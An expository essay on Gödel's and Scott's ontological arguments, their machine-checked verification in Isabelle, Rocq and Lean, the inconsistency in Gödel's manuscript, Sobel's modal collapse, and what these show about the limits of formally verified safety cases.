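# Gödel's Ontological Argument, Modal Collapse and Machine-Checked Safety Arguments

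## What a proof checker certifies and what a safety case must show

An ontological argument is an attempt to prove God's existence by reasoning alone. Anselm of Canterbury wrote the first in 1078, and philosophers have disputed it ever since. In 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel showed his fellow logician Dana Scott brief notes for a new version in the notation of modern logic. Scott changed it slightly and presented it in a seminar, and word of it spread quickly, as Benzmüller and Scott recall in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* (2025).

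In 2013 Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel-Paleo announced that they had verified the argument by computer. The conclusion follows from the axioms of Scott's version, but so does the statement that everything true is necessarily true, which philosophers call modal collapse. Many of them infer that at least one of the axioms is false. The computer check was still correct, because it covered only whether the conclusion follows from the axioms.

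Formal verification gives assurance that a conclusion follows from its premises, but someone still has to examine whether the premises are credible and what the formal conclusion means in the real world. This applies both to the ontological argument and to the machine-checked proofs that engineers offer as a reason to trust an aircraft or an AI system, a comparison Rushby (2013) drew directly in *The Ontological Argument in PVS*.

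### Valid arguments and sound ones

An argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever all its premises are. Here is an example adapted from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*: every toaster is made of gold, and everything made of gold can travel through time, so every toaster can travel through time. Both premises are false, but the argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if they were true.

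A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are all true, so the toaster argument is valid but unsound. A machine can check its validity without any information about toasters, because validity depends only on the argument's form (every A is B, every B is C, so every A is C), but checking its soundness also requires knowing what toasters are made of.

An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. Someone who rejects one of Gödel's axioms has removed a reason for believing in God but has not shown that God does not exist. Similarly, a system may be safe even if the safety argument for it has a false premise, but that argument does not justify believing that the system is safe.

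Logicians also call a system of rules "sound" if it never leads to an invalid result. A "soundness bug" in a proof checker is a failure of soundness in this sense. It is a programming error that lets the checker accept an invalid proof, regardless of whether the premises are true.

### Axioms, models and contradictions

An axiom is a statement that a proof assumes without proof, so a formal argument's axioms are its premises. A set of axioms is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. The usual way to show consistency is to find a model, an interpretation under which all the axioms are true. Checking every possible derivation is impossible because there are infinitely many.

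Both toaster premises are true if "toaster" means "spaniel", "made of gold" means "dog" and "can travel through time" means "mammal". Valid reasoning from true statements cannot lead to a contradiction, so the premises are consistent, even though they are false when the words have their ordinary meanings.

Rushby used this method on a formal version of Anselm's argument. He interpreted the "beings" as the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, "greater" as "numerically smaller", and "really exists" as "is less than 4". All three of his axioms hold under that interpretation, and the greatest being is zero. The model shows that the axioms don't contradict each other, but it doesn't support the theology.

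Inconsistency is much worse than an ordinary falsehood, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose that A and not-A are both true. Since A is true, "A or B" is true for any B. But not-A rules out A, so B must be true. Logicians now call this principle explosion, and William of Soissons found the argument for it in the twelfth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996). A proof from contradictory axioms is therefore valid but worthless, because the same axioms also prove the opposite conclusion.

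Some logicians reject explosion and have developed "paraconsistent" logics, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. They did so partly for practical uses, such as databases with conflicting entries. The proof checkers discussed here mostly use explosive logics, in which a hidden contradiction makes a proof worthless because every statement becomes provable.

### Possible worlds

Gödel's argument uses modal logic because it concerns what is necessary and what is possible. Modal logic adds two symbols to ordinary logic, □ and ◇, so that □A means "necessarily A" and ◇A means "possibly A". Logicians usually explain these symbols through possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. A world v is accessible from a world w if v counts as possible given the facts in w. The formula □A is true at w if A is true at every world accessible from w, and ◇A is true at w if A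 is true at at least one of them.

Different conditions on accessibility give different logics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* describes in detail. K, the weakest standard logic, imposes no condition. KB requires accessibility to be symmetric, so if world 2 is accessible from world 1, then world 1 is accessible from world 2. S5 also requires that every world be accessible from itself, and that if world 2 is accessible from world 1 and world 3 is accessible from world 2, then world 3 is accessible from world 1. The worlds in S5 therefore fall into groups within which every world is accessible from every other.

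Modal collapse is the formula φ → □φ, "if φ is true then φ is necessarily true". It fails in a model with two worlds, each accessible from itself and from the other, where it is raining in world 1 and dry in world 2. At world 1, "it is raining" is true, but "necessarily it is raining" is false because it is dry in world 2. Benzmüller and Scott used software to check whether the logic S5 implies modal collapse, and it returned a two-world counterexample of this kind. Any collapse therefore has to come from the axioms that Gödel and Scott added to the logic.

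The choice of logic matters too. If the weather stays the same but world 1 is no longer accessible from world 2, the only world accessible from world 2 is world 2 itself. It is dry there, so "necessarily it is dry" is true at world 2. World 2 is still accessible from world 1, so "possibly, it is necessarily dry" is true at world 1, even though it is raining there. If world 1 is made accessible from world 2 again, "necessarily it is dry" is no longer true at world 2, so "possibly, it is necessarily dry" is no longer true at world 1.

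In KB and S5, whatever is possibly necessary is true (◇□A → A), but in K this can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the principle "far from obvious", although it is equivalent to one that sounds more plausible, that if A is true, then A is necessarily possible. Gödel's argument needs this principle. Benzmüller and Scott found that the proof requires only one of the S5 conditions, symmetry, so anyone who accepts the checked proof also accepts symmetry along with the listed axioms.

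### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking proofs. Well-known examples are Isabelle/HOL, Lean, Rocq and PVS. The user supplies definitions, any extra axioms, and the statement to prove, then writes the proof or leaves it to automated search. The program accepts the proof only if the kernel, a small part of the program, confirms that each step follows from what came before.

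A small kernel is useful because nobody has to trust the rest of the software. In one demonstration, Benzmüller and Scott ran automated provers on Georg Cantor's theorem that no function from a set to the collection of its subsets reaches every subset. Two external provers quickly reported success, but Isabelle could not reconstruct their proofs from trusted steps, so the theorem still needed a proof written by hand.

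This division of labour suits AI language models, which are good at producing plausible proofs but are sometimes wrong. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that users don't need to trust a model's proof, because the kernel will reject it if it is incorrect.

According to the Lean reference manual, when the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the current file and the files it imports. A user may declare any axiom. The manual's chapter *Axioms* gives a two-line example that declares a falsehood as an axiom and then uses it to prove that 2 = 5. Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent, but a single command lists every axiom on which a theorem depends. A reader still has to decide whether to believe those axioms.

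The kernel also does not check whether the definitions are apt. Benzmüller and Scott illustrate this by loosening one condition in Cantor's theorem, so that the statement concerns functions from a set to any other set. The new version looks almost the same but is false, and Nitpick, an Isabelle tool that searches for small models and counterexamples, refuted it with two sets of one member each. Had the altered statement happened to be true, someone could have proved it, and the kernel would have accepted the proof without any sign that it was the wrong theorem.

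Logicians use the term misformalisation for a formal statement that does not express what its author meant. In software, the statement at risk is usually the specification, which sets out what a system must do. Better tools can reduce how much a human reviewer has to read. *Lean Atlas* (2026) describes a tool that removes whatever matters only to the proofs and keeps the definitions that can change a theorem's meaning, which the reviewer must still read. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) argues for using Lean to oversee arguments too complex for people to check unaided, with the verifier checking the answer and a human checking the question.

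The Lean manual recommends a stricter procedure for untrusted proofs. The user writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, and a separate tool then replays the proof and compares the theorem with that statement. The manual lists assumptions that remain, including that the kernel has no bugs and that the trusted statement has no errors. A July release of Lean (2026) fixed a bug that let a malicious program get any statement accepted, though not under the stricter procedure.

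### The form of a safety case

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people should believe that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It is also called an assurance case, especially when it concerns security or another property besides safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries with dangerous equipment adopted them, and people working on the most capable AI systems have done so since 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

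A safety case basically consists of claims, arguments and evidence. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses the claim "The train is safe". An engineer might support this with smaller claims, such as that the brakes can stop the train within the distance the signals allow. Records of brake tests would be evidence for that claim. The argument has to explain why the tests are relevant to the claim about the brakes, and why the smaller claims together are enough to support the larger one. A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine a claim or a step in the argument if it held, for example that every brake test took place on dry track.

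Safety cases for real systems can be very long, and their reasoning can go wrong. Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues (2020), in *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM*, cite logical fallacies, inadequate evidence and ambiguity in the diagrams engineers use to lay out their arguments as known problems. One proposed remedy is to put the argument into a machine-checked logic. Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, suggests that people assess the evidence, accept whatever passes some threshold of credibility as a premise, and use deductive logic to get from the premises to the conclusion. If that works, reviewers can stop worrying about the logic and spend their time on the premises. Some disagree that deductive logic fits, because they think a safety argument can only make its conclusion highly probable.

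A proof can also cover cases that tests miss. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) concerns protocols that keep many computers in agreement. Messages can arrive in so many different orders that even extensive testing cannot cover them all, though it can reveal failures. A proof covers every run that the formal model allows, but researchers still have to check by hand that the model faithfully captures the protocol they meant and the assumptions behind it.

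Foster and colleagues show the benefits of formal proof in a case study of Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure area with a card reader and a fingerprint reader. They rebuilt its specification in Isabelle and proved three security properties that the original documents had supported only with semi-formal arguments. They also found that the original specification lacked several invariants (conditions that must hold in every state of the system) that the proofs needed. They nonetheless hold that no assurance case can ever be completely formal, because people have to validate the formal model by informal means. A theorem about the fingerprint reader in the model applies to the real reader only to the extent that the two match.

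Once a proof has passed the checker, Rushby would have a regulator ask whether the theorem supports the real-world conclusion, whether the axioms are true of the real world, and whether the formal construction represents the informal argument. Beyond these questions, the checker may be faulty, the axioms may contradict each other, or the argument may be circular, with a premise that already contains the conclusion. The axioms may also have a trivialising consequence, as Scott's do, meaning a further theorem that empties the conclusion of its intended content.

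The table sorts these problems into five kinds. Only a faulty checker makes the proof itself invalid. In the other four cases, the theorem still follows from the axioms.

| Defect | Example | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts an invalid proof | The Lean kernel bug repaired in July 2026 | Checking the proof again with an independently written kernel |
| The axioms are contradictory | The axioms in Gödel's own 1970 manuscript | Deriving a contradiction; a model rules the defect out |
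| The axioms are consistent but false, or have a trivialising consequence | Scott's axioms, which imply modal collapse | Comparing the axioms with the facts; working out what else they imply |
| A premise already contains the conclusion | A formal version of Anselm's argument in which the conclusion also proves the premise | Trying to prove the premise from the conclusion |
| The formal statement is not the intended one | Cantor's theorem with one condition loosened | Reading the definitions; searching for counterexamples |

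## Gödel's manuscript, Scott's version and the computer check

### How two versions came to circulate

In the spring of 1970, Gödel met Scott at Princeton's philosophy department and asked him in confidence to preserve some papers, including the sketch of the ontological argument, in case Gödel fell ill and died. Soon afterwards, Scott mentioned the proof in his seminar as an amusing application of logic, without Gödel's permission. Benzmüller and Scott call this very unprofessional and write that Scott still feels embarrassed about it. Scott left for a chair at Oxford shortly after the seminar and never discussed the matter with Gödel.

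After Gödel's death in 1978, a two-page manuscript dated 10 February 1970 was found among his papers. It is fuller than the sketch Scott saw, and its axioms and definitions differ slightly from Scott's. Jordan Howard Sobel's book *Logic and Theism* (2004) prints both versions. Gödel had also written earlier versions, three of which Kanckos and Lethen transcribed from his shorthand notes in *The Development of Gödel's Ontological Proof* (2019). They also found the words "ontological proof" under Anselm's name in Gödel's notes from a 1925 lecture course.

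Gödel said around 1977 that reading Leibniz had suggested the proof to him. Leibniz had noticed that Anselm's argument assumes, without proof, that God's existence is possible. He thought this possibility should follow from the notion of a perfect being. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo's *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers* points out that Gödel's argument includes a proof of it.

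### Scott's axioms and definitions

Scott's version has five axioms and three definitions. Its only undefined term is P, where P(φ) means that φ is a positive property. Gödel wrote little about what "positive" means, and the axioms only restrict which properties can be positive. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any properties, x and y for beings, and ¬φ for the property of lacking φ. The formulas follow Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo's *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* (2013).

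| Label | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | P(¬φ) ↔ ¬P(φ) | Of a property and its negation, exactly one is positive |
| A2 | (P(φ) ∧ □∀x(φ(x) → ψ(x))) → P(ψ) | Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is positive |
| God-like | G(x) ↔ ∀φ(P(φ) → φ(x)) | A God-like being has every positive property |
| A3 | P(G) | Being God-like is a positive property |
| A4 | P(φ) → □P(φ) | A positive property is necessarily positive |
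| Essence | φ ess x ↔ φ(x) ∧ ∀ψ(ψ(x) → □∀y(φ(y) → ψ(y))) | An essence of x is a property that x has and that necessarily implies every property x has |
| Necessary existence | NE(x) ↔ ∀φ(φ ess x → □∃y φ(y)) | x has necessary existence if, for every essence of x, it is necessary that something has that essence |
| A5 | P(NE) | Necessary existence is a positive property |

Under A1, no property is neutral, so either being left-handed or not being left-handed is positive. Under A2, any property that follows from a positive property is also positive, so if being all-powerful is positive, then having some power is too.

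In the argument's least familiar definition, an essence of a thing is a property from which all its other properties follow. If only arithmetical properties count, being an even prime is an essence of the number 2, because nothing else could be an even prime.

Benzmüller and Scott answer the possible objection that necessary existence is a circular notion because the argument is supposed to end with a being that exists necessarily. They reply that the definition requires only that something in every accessible world has the essence, and that this could be a different being in each world. A5 by itself also doesn't imply that anything has necessary existence.

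*Demodalising Gödel's God?* (Benzmüller 2026) includes a concordance that matches four of Scott's five axioms to axioms in Gödel's manuscript, where they are numbered differently. In place of the fifth, A3, Gödel has an axiom that the conjunction of two positive properties is positive. For example, if being wise and being just are each positive, so is being both wise and just. The other difference is that Gödel's definition of essence lacks the clause φ(x), which requires x to have the property φ. This small omission makes Gödel's axioms contradictory.

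### The proof

The proof begins with a theorem Scott labels T1, which says that for any positive property, something could have it: P(φ) → ◇∃x φ(x). Suppose that φ is positive but nothing could have it. Then "everything with φ also has ψ" is necessarily true for every ψ, because there could never be a counterexample. So φ necessarily implies ¬φ, and by A2, ¬φ is also positive. But A1 forbids φ and ¬φ from both being positive, so something could have φ.

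By A3, being God-like is itself a positive property. T1 then gives ◇∃x G(x), the possibility of a God-like being.

The next theorem, T2, is that being God-like is an essence of any God-like being. Suppose x is God-like and has some property ψ. If ψ were not positive, ¬ψ would be positive by A1, and x would have ¬ψ because it has every positive property. It can't have both ψ and ¬ψ, so ψ must be positive. By A4, ψ is also positive in every accessible world, so any God-like being there has it. Since ψ could be any property of x, being God-like necessarily implies every property x has. The definition of an essence also requires x to have the essence itself, which it does because x is God-like.

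Suppose a God-like being exists in some world. It has necessary existence, because A5 makes that a positive property. Being God-like is one of its essences by T2, so the definition of necessary existence implies that there is a God-like being in every accessible world. This argument works in any world, so if there is a God-like being, then necessarily there is one (∃x G(x) → □∃x G(x)).

The last step is to show that if a God-like being is possible, one exists necessarily. Let w be the actual world. Since a God-like being is possible, one exists in some world v accessible from w, and hence in every world accessible from v. If accessibility is symmetric, w is accessible from v, so a God-like being exists in w too, and therefore in every world accessible from w. This conclusion, □∃x G(x), is Scott's theorem T3.

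Two God-like beings would have exactly the same properties, because each has all the positive ones and, by the reasoning for T2, no others. The first has the property of being identical to the first, so the second must have it too. There is therefore at most one God-like being.

*Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (Benzmüller, 2026) records what each of these results depends on, using Lean's command for listing axioms.

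| Result | Axioms used | Condition on accessibility |
|---|---|---|
| Something could have any given positive property (T1) | A1, A2 | None |
| Being God-like is an essence of any God-like being (T2) | A1, A4 | None |
| There is at most one God-like being | A1 | None |
| Necessarily, a God-like being exists (T3) | A1 to A5 | Symmetry |

Lean lists only the axioms that one particular proof used, and another proof might need fewer. An early version of one of Benzmüller's proofs depended on there being at least one individual, only because an automated simplification step happened to use that assumption. If an axiom is missing from the list, the theorem can be proved without it, but a listed axiom may also be unnecessary. To show that an axiom is needed, someone has to find a model in which the other axioms are true and the theorem is false.

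### Translating modal logic for the provers

Gödel's argument combines necessity and possibility with quantifiers over properties ("every positive property"). The leading automated provers had no symbols for necessity (□) or possibility (◇), but they could handle classical higher-order logic, in which one can quantify over properties and functions as well as individuals. Benzmüller and Lawrence Paulson had already worked out how to express modal logic in classical higher-order logic, and Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo extended their method to Gödel's argument.

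The translation treats a modal statement as a property of worlds. "It is raining" becomes the property that a world has if it is raining there. A property of beings, such as being God-like, becomes a relation between beings and worlds, so G(x, w) means that x is God-like in world w. An ordinary relation r stands for accessibility, and the two modal symbols turn into quantifiers over accessible worlds:

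- □A at world w becomes ∀v(r(w, v) → A(v)).
- ◇A at world w becomes ∃v(r(w, v) ∧ A(v)).

A formula is valid if it holds at every world. The statement that a God-like being is possible therefore becomes ∀w∃v(r(w, v) ∧ ∃x G(x, v)), which has no modal symbols. Changing the modal logic requires changing only the assumptions about r. With no assumptions the logic is K, and adding ∀w∀v(r(w, v) → r(v, w)) gives KB.

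The user also has to decide whether "there is" covers all possible beings or only those that exist in the world in question. Benzmüller and Scott mostly use the narrower reading for beings, with an extra predicate for existing in a world. On that reading a world may be empty, so the logic itself does not guarantee that any being exists. They also ran the argument on the wider reading and on a mixture of the two, and Scott's proof succeeds in all three.

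Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo announced their results in August 2013. They had first written a detailed proof by hand and encoded the axioms in a standard input language for provers. They then used the model finder Nitpick to test the axioms for consistency, and the provers LEO-II and Satallax to prove the theorems. Finally, they formalised the argument in two proof assistants, Coq (now called Rocq) and Isabelle. LEO-II was the first program to find the proofs automatically. In later timings, LEO-II and Satallax each proved T1 in a tenth of a second.

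Benzmüller's Lean version adds a check by another kernel and covers all the files behind the 2025 paper. A comparison program found all 548 pairs of statements in the Isabelle and Lean versions identical. Benzmüller wrote the Lean version with the help of Anthropic's Claude, but the result does not depend on Claude's reliability, because Lean's kernel checked every proof and the comparison program checked the statements. Three proof assistants now agree, so a bug in one kernel is no longer a plausible explanation for the result.

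All three versions use the same translation, however, so they could share a mistake in it. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo reduce this risk by giving a proof sketch that a modal formula is valid exactly when its translation is. Woltzenlogel Paleo and Annika Kanckos also proved Scott's theorem by hand, using rules for modal logic instead of a translation, and one of their proofs needs only KB.

A subtler problem is that the translated language can express more than the modal one. It has variables for worlds, so it can express the property "being in world w", while the modal language has no way to name a world. If a prover used such a property in a proof, the result would be a theorem of the translation but might not be one of the modal logic that Gödel was using. For *Proofs Without Nominals*, Benzmüller (2026) wrote a program to look for such steps. It cleared 313 of the 427 results in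 the Isabelle files without changes to their proofs. The other 114 contained terms that a prover had introduced and the program could not clear, but each now has a replacement proof that passes. The results therefore do not depend on the extra expressive power, which the kernel could not have shown because it checks proofs in the translated language.

### Why the last step needs symmetry

The proof of T3 uses symmetry once, to return from v to w. Every earlier step works in K. Gödel's readers had usually assumed that the argument needs S5, and critics had objected to S5. KB turned out to be enough, so part of their objection no longer applies.

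In the modal logic K, Scott's axioms do not prove that a God-like being necessarily exists. When Benzmüller and Scott dropped the assumption of symmetry, Nitpick confirmed this with a counterexample that has two worlds and one being. World 1 is accessible from both worlds, but world 2 is accessible only from itself. All five axioms are true in both worlds, but the being exists only in world 1, where it is God-like.

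A God-like being is possible in world 2, because world 1 is accessible from there and has one. That being exists necessarily in world 1, since no other world is accessible from world 1. But it doesn't exist in world 2, so T3 is false there. The weather example had the same arrangement of worlds, and there too something was possibly necessary but not true.

The other two conditions of S5 are not enough to prove T3. In this counterexample every world is accessible from itself, and any world that can be reached in two steps can also be reached in one. The logic with just those two conditions is called S4, and Nitpick refuted T3 in S4 as well. Someone who accepts all of Scott's axioms can therefore still reject his conclusion by denying that accessibility is symmetric. Benzmüller and Scott call the corresponding principle "rather uncontroversial", but the step from a possible God to an actual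 one depends on it.

### The contradiction in Gödel's manuscript

In Gödel's 1970 manuscript, a property φ is an essence of x if φ necessarily implies every property x has, whether or not x has φ. Scott's definition also requires x to have φ.

Logicians call a property that nothing could have, such as being different from oneself, the empty property. "Everything that differs from itself is wise" is necessarily true, because nothing differs from itself, and the same holds with any other property in place of "wise". So the empty property necessarily implies every property, which makes it an essence of every being, including God, by Gödel's definition.

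A being has necessary existence only if, for each of its essences, it is necessary that something has that essence. The empty property is one of these essences, so if a being had necessary existence, every accessible world would contain something that is not identical to itself. This is impossible, so nothing could have necessary existence. But A5 makes necessary existence a positive property, and by T1 every positive property could have an instance. T1 follows from A1 and A2 alone, and both are in Gödel's manuscript, so his axioms contradict each other.

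The contradiction arises even in K, so no change to the modal logic between K and S5 would remove it. A being could have necessary existence only in a world from which no world is accessible, because "in every accessible world, something differs from itself" is trivially true there. But T1 rules out such worlds, since it guarantees that every world has access to one in which something has necessary existence.

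According to Benzmüller's Lean version, the derivation of the contradiction uses only Gödel's counterparts of A1, A2 and A5 and the assumption that at least one world exists. It does not use the definition of a God-like being, the axiom about conjunctions or A4. Because anything follows from a contradiction, Gödel's axioms imply both that God exists and that God does not.

LEO-II found this contradiction automatically in 2013. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that philosophers had by then discussed the argument for about forty years without noticing it. The two researchers listed the result in their announcement that August, but they took a long time to understand and verify the prover's refutation. They published an explanation in 2016. Benzmüller and Scott (2025) give a version with only six steps in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's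 Variants of the Ontological Argument (Isabelle/HOL dataset)*, and Isabelle checks each step.

Robert Adams had come close to identifying the inconsistency. His introduction to the argument for Gödel's *Collected Works* (1995) noted that a property necessarily false of everything would have to be an essence of each thing, and that undesirable conclusions follow, but it did not state that the axioms are inconsistent. Benzmüller and Scott think he had apparently recognised the problem, and they credit LEO-II with discovering it independently.

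Scott avoided the contradiction by adding the missing clause because he found it natural, and he told Kanckos and Lethen that he had not known consistency depended on it. Kanckos and Lethen point out that the clause also occurs in Gödel's earlier notes, in the version they conjecture to be the last before 1970. It is therefore quite plausible that Gödel left it out of the manuscript by mistake, although Benzmüller and Scott leave open whether he omitted it on purpose.

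The contradiction affects Gödel's 1970 text much more than the idea behind it. Adding "and x has the property φ itself, too" to the definition of essence is enough to block it, because nothing has the empty property, so that property is no longer an essence of anything. Benzmüller and Scott also found a repair that keeps Gödel's definition of essence but changes what it means for one property to necessarily imply another, so that the empty property no longer implies anything.

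### Gödel's footnote about conjunctions

The repaired manuscript still does not prove that a God-like being is possible. Gödel's axiom states that the conjunction of two positive properties is positive, and applying it repeatedly extends this to any finite number. But a God-like being has all the positive properties, and there may be infinitely many. The automated provers could not complete the proof from the axiom in this form.

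Gödel had added a footnote extending the axiom to "any number of summands", meaning any number of properties joined by "and". Benzmüller and Scott formalised this as an axiom that every conjunction of positive properties is positive, even an infinite one. Being God-like is the conjunction of all positive properties, so it is positive, and the rest of the proof follows. Scott had assumed as A3 that being God-like is positive, rather than deriving it.

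The general axiom turned out to be stronger than it looks, because "any number" includes none and one. Every being satisfies a conjunction of no properties, so the axiom implies that the universal property, which every being has, is positive. Being God-like is also positive, because it is the conjunction of all positive properties. Applying the axiom to this single property implies that any property that necessarily belongs to exactly the same beings is positive too. Suppose that a God-like being is impossible. Then being God-like and the empty property, which no being has, necessarily belong to exactly the same beings, namely none, so the empty property is positive. But its negation is the universal property, which is also positive, and A1 rules out both being positive. A God-like being is therefore possible, and this proof uses only A1 and the general axiom, applied to all the positive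 properties, to none and to one.

Benzmüller considers this "arguably more than Gödel's footnote intends". In *Proofs Without Nominals* he shows that the general axiom, together with A1 and A2, proves in K that every world has a God-like being, which Scott's own axioms are not enough to prove there. He finds this proof too quick to be convincing and proposes restricting the axiom to conjunctions of at least two different properties. With this restriction and Scott's definition of essence, the conclusion still follows in S4, without symmetry.

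Whether the argument needs symmetry depends on how one formalises a footnote of a few words. These proofs all pass the checker, so choosing between them depends on what Gödel probably meant. His notes from 1952 and 1953 don't settle that, because their version of the axiom has no restriction either.

### What a model with one world and one being proves

LEO-II found a contradiction in Gödel's axioms, so it is reasonable to ask whether Scott's contain one too. A model of Scott's axioms shows that they are consistent, as Rushby's model did for Anselm's argument.

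Nitpick searches for models by fixing a small number of worlds and beings and looking for an interpretation that makes all the axioms true. One world and one being are enough for Scott's axioms. The world is accessible from itself, and the being exists in it. There are then just two properties, one that the being has and one that it lacks, and only the first is positive.

It is easy to check the axioms by hand:

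- A1 holds because each of the two properties is the negation of the other, and exactly one of them is positive.
- A2 holds because the positive property does not imply the empty one.
- The being has the only positive property, so it is God-like. Being God-like is therefore the property it has, which is positive, as A3 requires.
- A4 holds because there is no other world in which a property could stop being positive.
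- The being's only essence is the property it has. Something has that property in every accessible world, so the being has necessary existence, and A5 holds.

The model shows that Scott's axioms are consistent, so the contradiction LEO-II found does not arise in his version. It does not show that the axioms are true of the actual world. The model's single being could be a pebble in a universe with nothing else in it, and the pebble would count as God-like because "positive" here means only "true of the pebble". The model also has only one world, where whatever is true is automatically necessary, so it cannot show whether the axioms imply modal collapse.

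A search that finds no model is less informative. Nitpick found none for Gödel's original axioms, as one would expect of contradictory axioms, but a search through finite models would also fail for consistent axioms that have only infinite models. For example, no finite collection of numbers satisfies all three of these statements: every number has a greater one, no number is greater than itself, and if a is greater than b and b is greater than c, then a is greater than c. The proof that Gödel's axioms are inconsistent came from LEO-II, which derived a contradiction from them.

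Nitpick's models also differ from proofs because the kernel does not check them when Nitpick reports them. In *Demodalising Gödel's God?* Benzmüller therefore separates the two kinds of result. For an important countermodel, he writes out the interpretation that Nitpick found and proves within Isabelle that it has the required features, so nobody needs to trust Nitpick. The Lean version does not do this for the models in the 2025 paper. Lean has no equivalent tool, so the outcomes of 65 Nitpick runs are recorded as comments. The difference hardly matters for the model that contains only one being, because a reader can check it in a few minutes.

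Models can also expose unintended readings of the axioms. Nitpick found two models with one world and one being for the repair that changes the meaning of "necessarily implies". One is the model above. In the other, the being does not exist in the world, nothing is God-like, and the empty property is positive while the property that everything has is not. The axioms up to that point allowed this reading, although it reverses the usual meaning of "positive". Adding the general axiom about conjunctions rules it out.

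Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo wrote in their first announcement that critical discussion of the concepts, definitions and axioms "remains a human responsibility". Benzmüller and Scott illustrated why with an experiment. They defined an Evil-like being as one that has every non-positive property. Scott's A1 and A2 imply that no such being exists, because it would need the empty property, which nothing can have. They then rewrote the axioms so that the non-positive properties took the role of the positive ones, and Isabelle accepted a proof that an Evil-like being necessarily exists. Only the labels have changed, so this being has exactly the same properties as the God-like being of the original argument.

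## How Gödel's axioms prove that every truth is necessary

Scott's axioms imply that a God-like being exists. In 1987 the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel published a proof that they also imply modal collapse, φ → □φ for every sentence φ. Under these axioms, if it rained today, then today could not have been dry.

Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo explain in *The Ontological Modal Collapse as a Collapse of the Square of Opposition* that ontological arguments typically claim that if God's existence is possible, then it is necessary. Normally the inference holds only in the other direction, from necessity to possibility. Gödel's axioms allow the inference from possibility to necessity for the sentence "there is a God-like being". Sobel's theorem shows that they allow it for every other sentence too.

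### Sobel's derivation

The derivation below is in S5 and follows the account of Sobel's proof in *Sobel on Gödel's Ontological Proof* (Koons, 2005). It uses two theorems that follow from Scott's axioms: T2, that being God-like is an essence of any God-like being, and T3, that a God-like being necessarily exists. Suppose that it rained today in a certain town.

| Step | Statement | What it uses |
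|---|---|---|
| 1 | It rained today (φ) | Assumption |
| 2 | There is a God-like being; call it g | T3, and the S5 rule that whatever is necessary is true |
| 3 | There is a property R, "being such that it rained today" | Comprehension |
| 4 | g has R | Steps 1 to 3 |
| 5 | Necessarily, every God-like being has R: □∀y(G(y) → R(y)) | T2 and the definition of essence, applied to step 4 |
| 6 | Necessarily, there is a God-like being: □∃y G(y) | T3 |
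| 7 | Necessarily, something has R: □∃y R(y) | Steps 5 and 6 |
| 8 | Necessarily, it rained today (□φ) | Step 7 and the meaning of R |

Every accessible world contains a God-like being that has the property of being such that it rained today. Nothing has that property in a world where it didn't rain, so it rained in every accessible world. The argument works even if the God-like being differs from world to world.

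The derivation uses only one fact about the rain, that it fell. Any other true sentence could replace the one about rain, so φ → □φ holds for every φ. The converse, □φ → φ, already holds in S5, so □φ and φ are equivalent.

Modal collapse also implies that every possible sentence is true. If a possible sentence were false, its negation would be true. Since every truth is necessary, the negation would be necessary, and the original sentence would be impossible, which is a contradiction.

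The collapse doesn't need all of S5. *Modal Collapse in Gödel's Ontological Proof* (Kovač 2012) proves that □φ and φ are equivalent in KB, where the only condition on accessibility is symmetry. The derivation fails in K because T3 fails there. Benzmüller and Scott found that the two-world model that refutes T3 in K can also refute the collapse. No God-like being exists in world 2, but this truth isn't necessary there, because one exists in world 1, which is accessible from world 2. Denying symmetry therefore blocks both Sobel's theorem and the proof that God exists.

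Isabelle has checked proofs of the collapse from Scott's axioms and from the repaired versions of Gödel's manuscript. The collapse follows whether "there is" covers all possible beings or only those that exist in the world in question.

### The assumption missing from the list

Step 3 uses comprehension, the principle that every formula defines a property. "Being such that it rained today" is an odd property because it has nothing to do with the thing that has it. Everything has it in a world where it rained today, including teacups and prime numbers, and nothing has it in a world where it didn't.

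Sobel could accept such a property because, as Koons explains, he took a property to be just a way of assigning a set of things to each possible world. Any such assignment counts, including one that gives every rainy world the set of all its inhabitants and every dry world the empty set. Requiring the formula to mention the thing in question would not rule this property out, because "it rained today and x is identical to x" mentions x and defines the same property.

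The collapse depends on comprehension, which is not among Scott's five axioms or three definitions. Isabelle's logic includes it, because the user can turn any formula into a property by writing λx in front of it. Lean has the same device built into its language, so its command for listing axioms would not show comprehension either. A reader could therefore examine every axiom on the list and still miss this assumption.

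The modal logic that Benzmüller and Scott use has full comprehension but does not by itself imply the collapse. The problem arises when comprehension is combined with Gödel's definition of essence, which requires a thing's essence to imply every property the thing has. If those properties include being such that it rained today, God's essence has to imply that it rained today.

### What is lost

The ontological argument is supposed to prove that God exists necessarily, unlike pebbles and people, which might not have existed. But if every sentence φ is equivalent to □φ, then "God necessarily exists" is no stronger a claim than "God exists".

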